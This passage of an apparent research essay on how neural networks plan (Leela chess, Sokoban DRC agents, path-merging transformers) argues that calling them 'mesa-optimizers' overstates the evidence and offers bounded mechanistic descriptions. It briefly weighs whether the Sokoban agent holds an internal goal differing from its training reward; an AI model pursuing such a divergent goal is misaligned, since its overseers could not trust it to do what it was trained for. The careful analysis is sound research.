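The way the network chooses also fits the definition poorly. It chooses the strongest arrow, and an arrow's strength measures neither the reward nor the number of steps. One could say that the agent has an internal goal that ignores route length, or that it has no such goal, only a mechanism that usually produces short routes because they connect sooner. The experiment with routes of 13 and 7 squares is compatible with both descriptions. Under the second, the agent has no internal objective that could differ from the training reward.

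That experiment also gives only weak evidence that the agent pursues a different goal in practice. The researchers had to write two nearly finished routes into the network's memory to produce the result. In ordinary play, the shorter route usually connects first, so the agent behaves much as the step penalty encourages. Calling the arrows "the value function" also makes it easy to confuse them with the network's separate estimate of future reward, which doesn't seem to affect its choice of route.

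Taufeeque and colleagues' looser definition fits better, because the network has a learned internal process that builds plans and controls its actions. Under that definition, "mesa-optimizer" means little more than "learned to plan", but many readers will also assume an explicit goal that the system would pursue by new means in new situations. The network solves some unfamiliar boards, but its routes fade after about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures, or the same architecture trained on another game, might learn a different algorithm.

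The term is even less justified for Leela. Jenner points out that a network could run a chess-specific search without representing the aim of winning. He also thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a general search procedure that someone could redirect towards a different goal.

### Descriptions to use instead

When space is short, a writer can say that Leela looks ahead, the Sokoban agent plans routes, and the path-merging transformers work out which vertices are reachable. With a full sentence, the writer can also give the limits of each mechanism.

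For Leela:

In tactical positions with one clear reply at each turn, Leela uses information about its own next move, and sometimes about one or two later ones. This information is stored on the squares where those moves would land. Leela can look ahead this way from two possible first moves at once. It plays the move with the highest score after its last layer, which isn't always the one that the look-ahead supports.

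For the Sokoban agents:

On levels like those it was trained on, a DRC agent marks squares with the directions in which it will push boxes, and it extends these routes from boxes and targets at the same time, for up to about 10 to 15 squares. It can hold competing routes for the same box until the one marked most strongly on the box's square suppresses the others. Extra ticks often improve the plan.

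For the path-merging transformers:

On graphs of the sizes it has learned to handle, a path-merging transformer stores, for each vertex, a set of vertices reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets along all branches at once, at most doubling how far they reach. The model then outputs a neighbour of the start from which the goal can be reached, provided the goal isn't much deeper than the goals in its training data.
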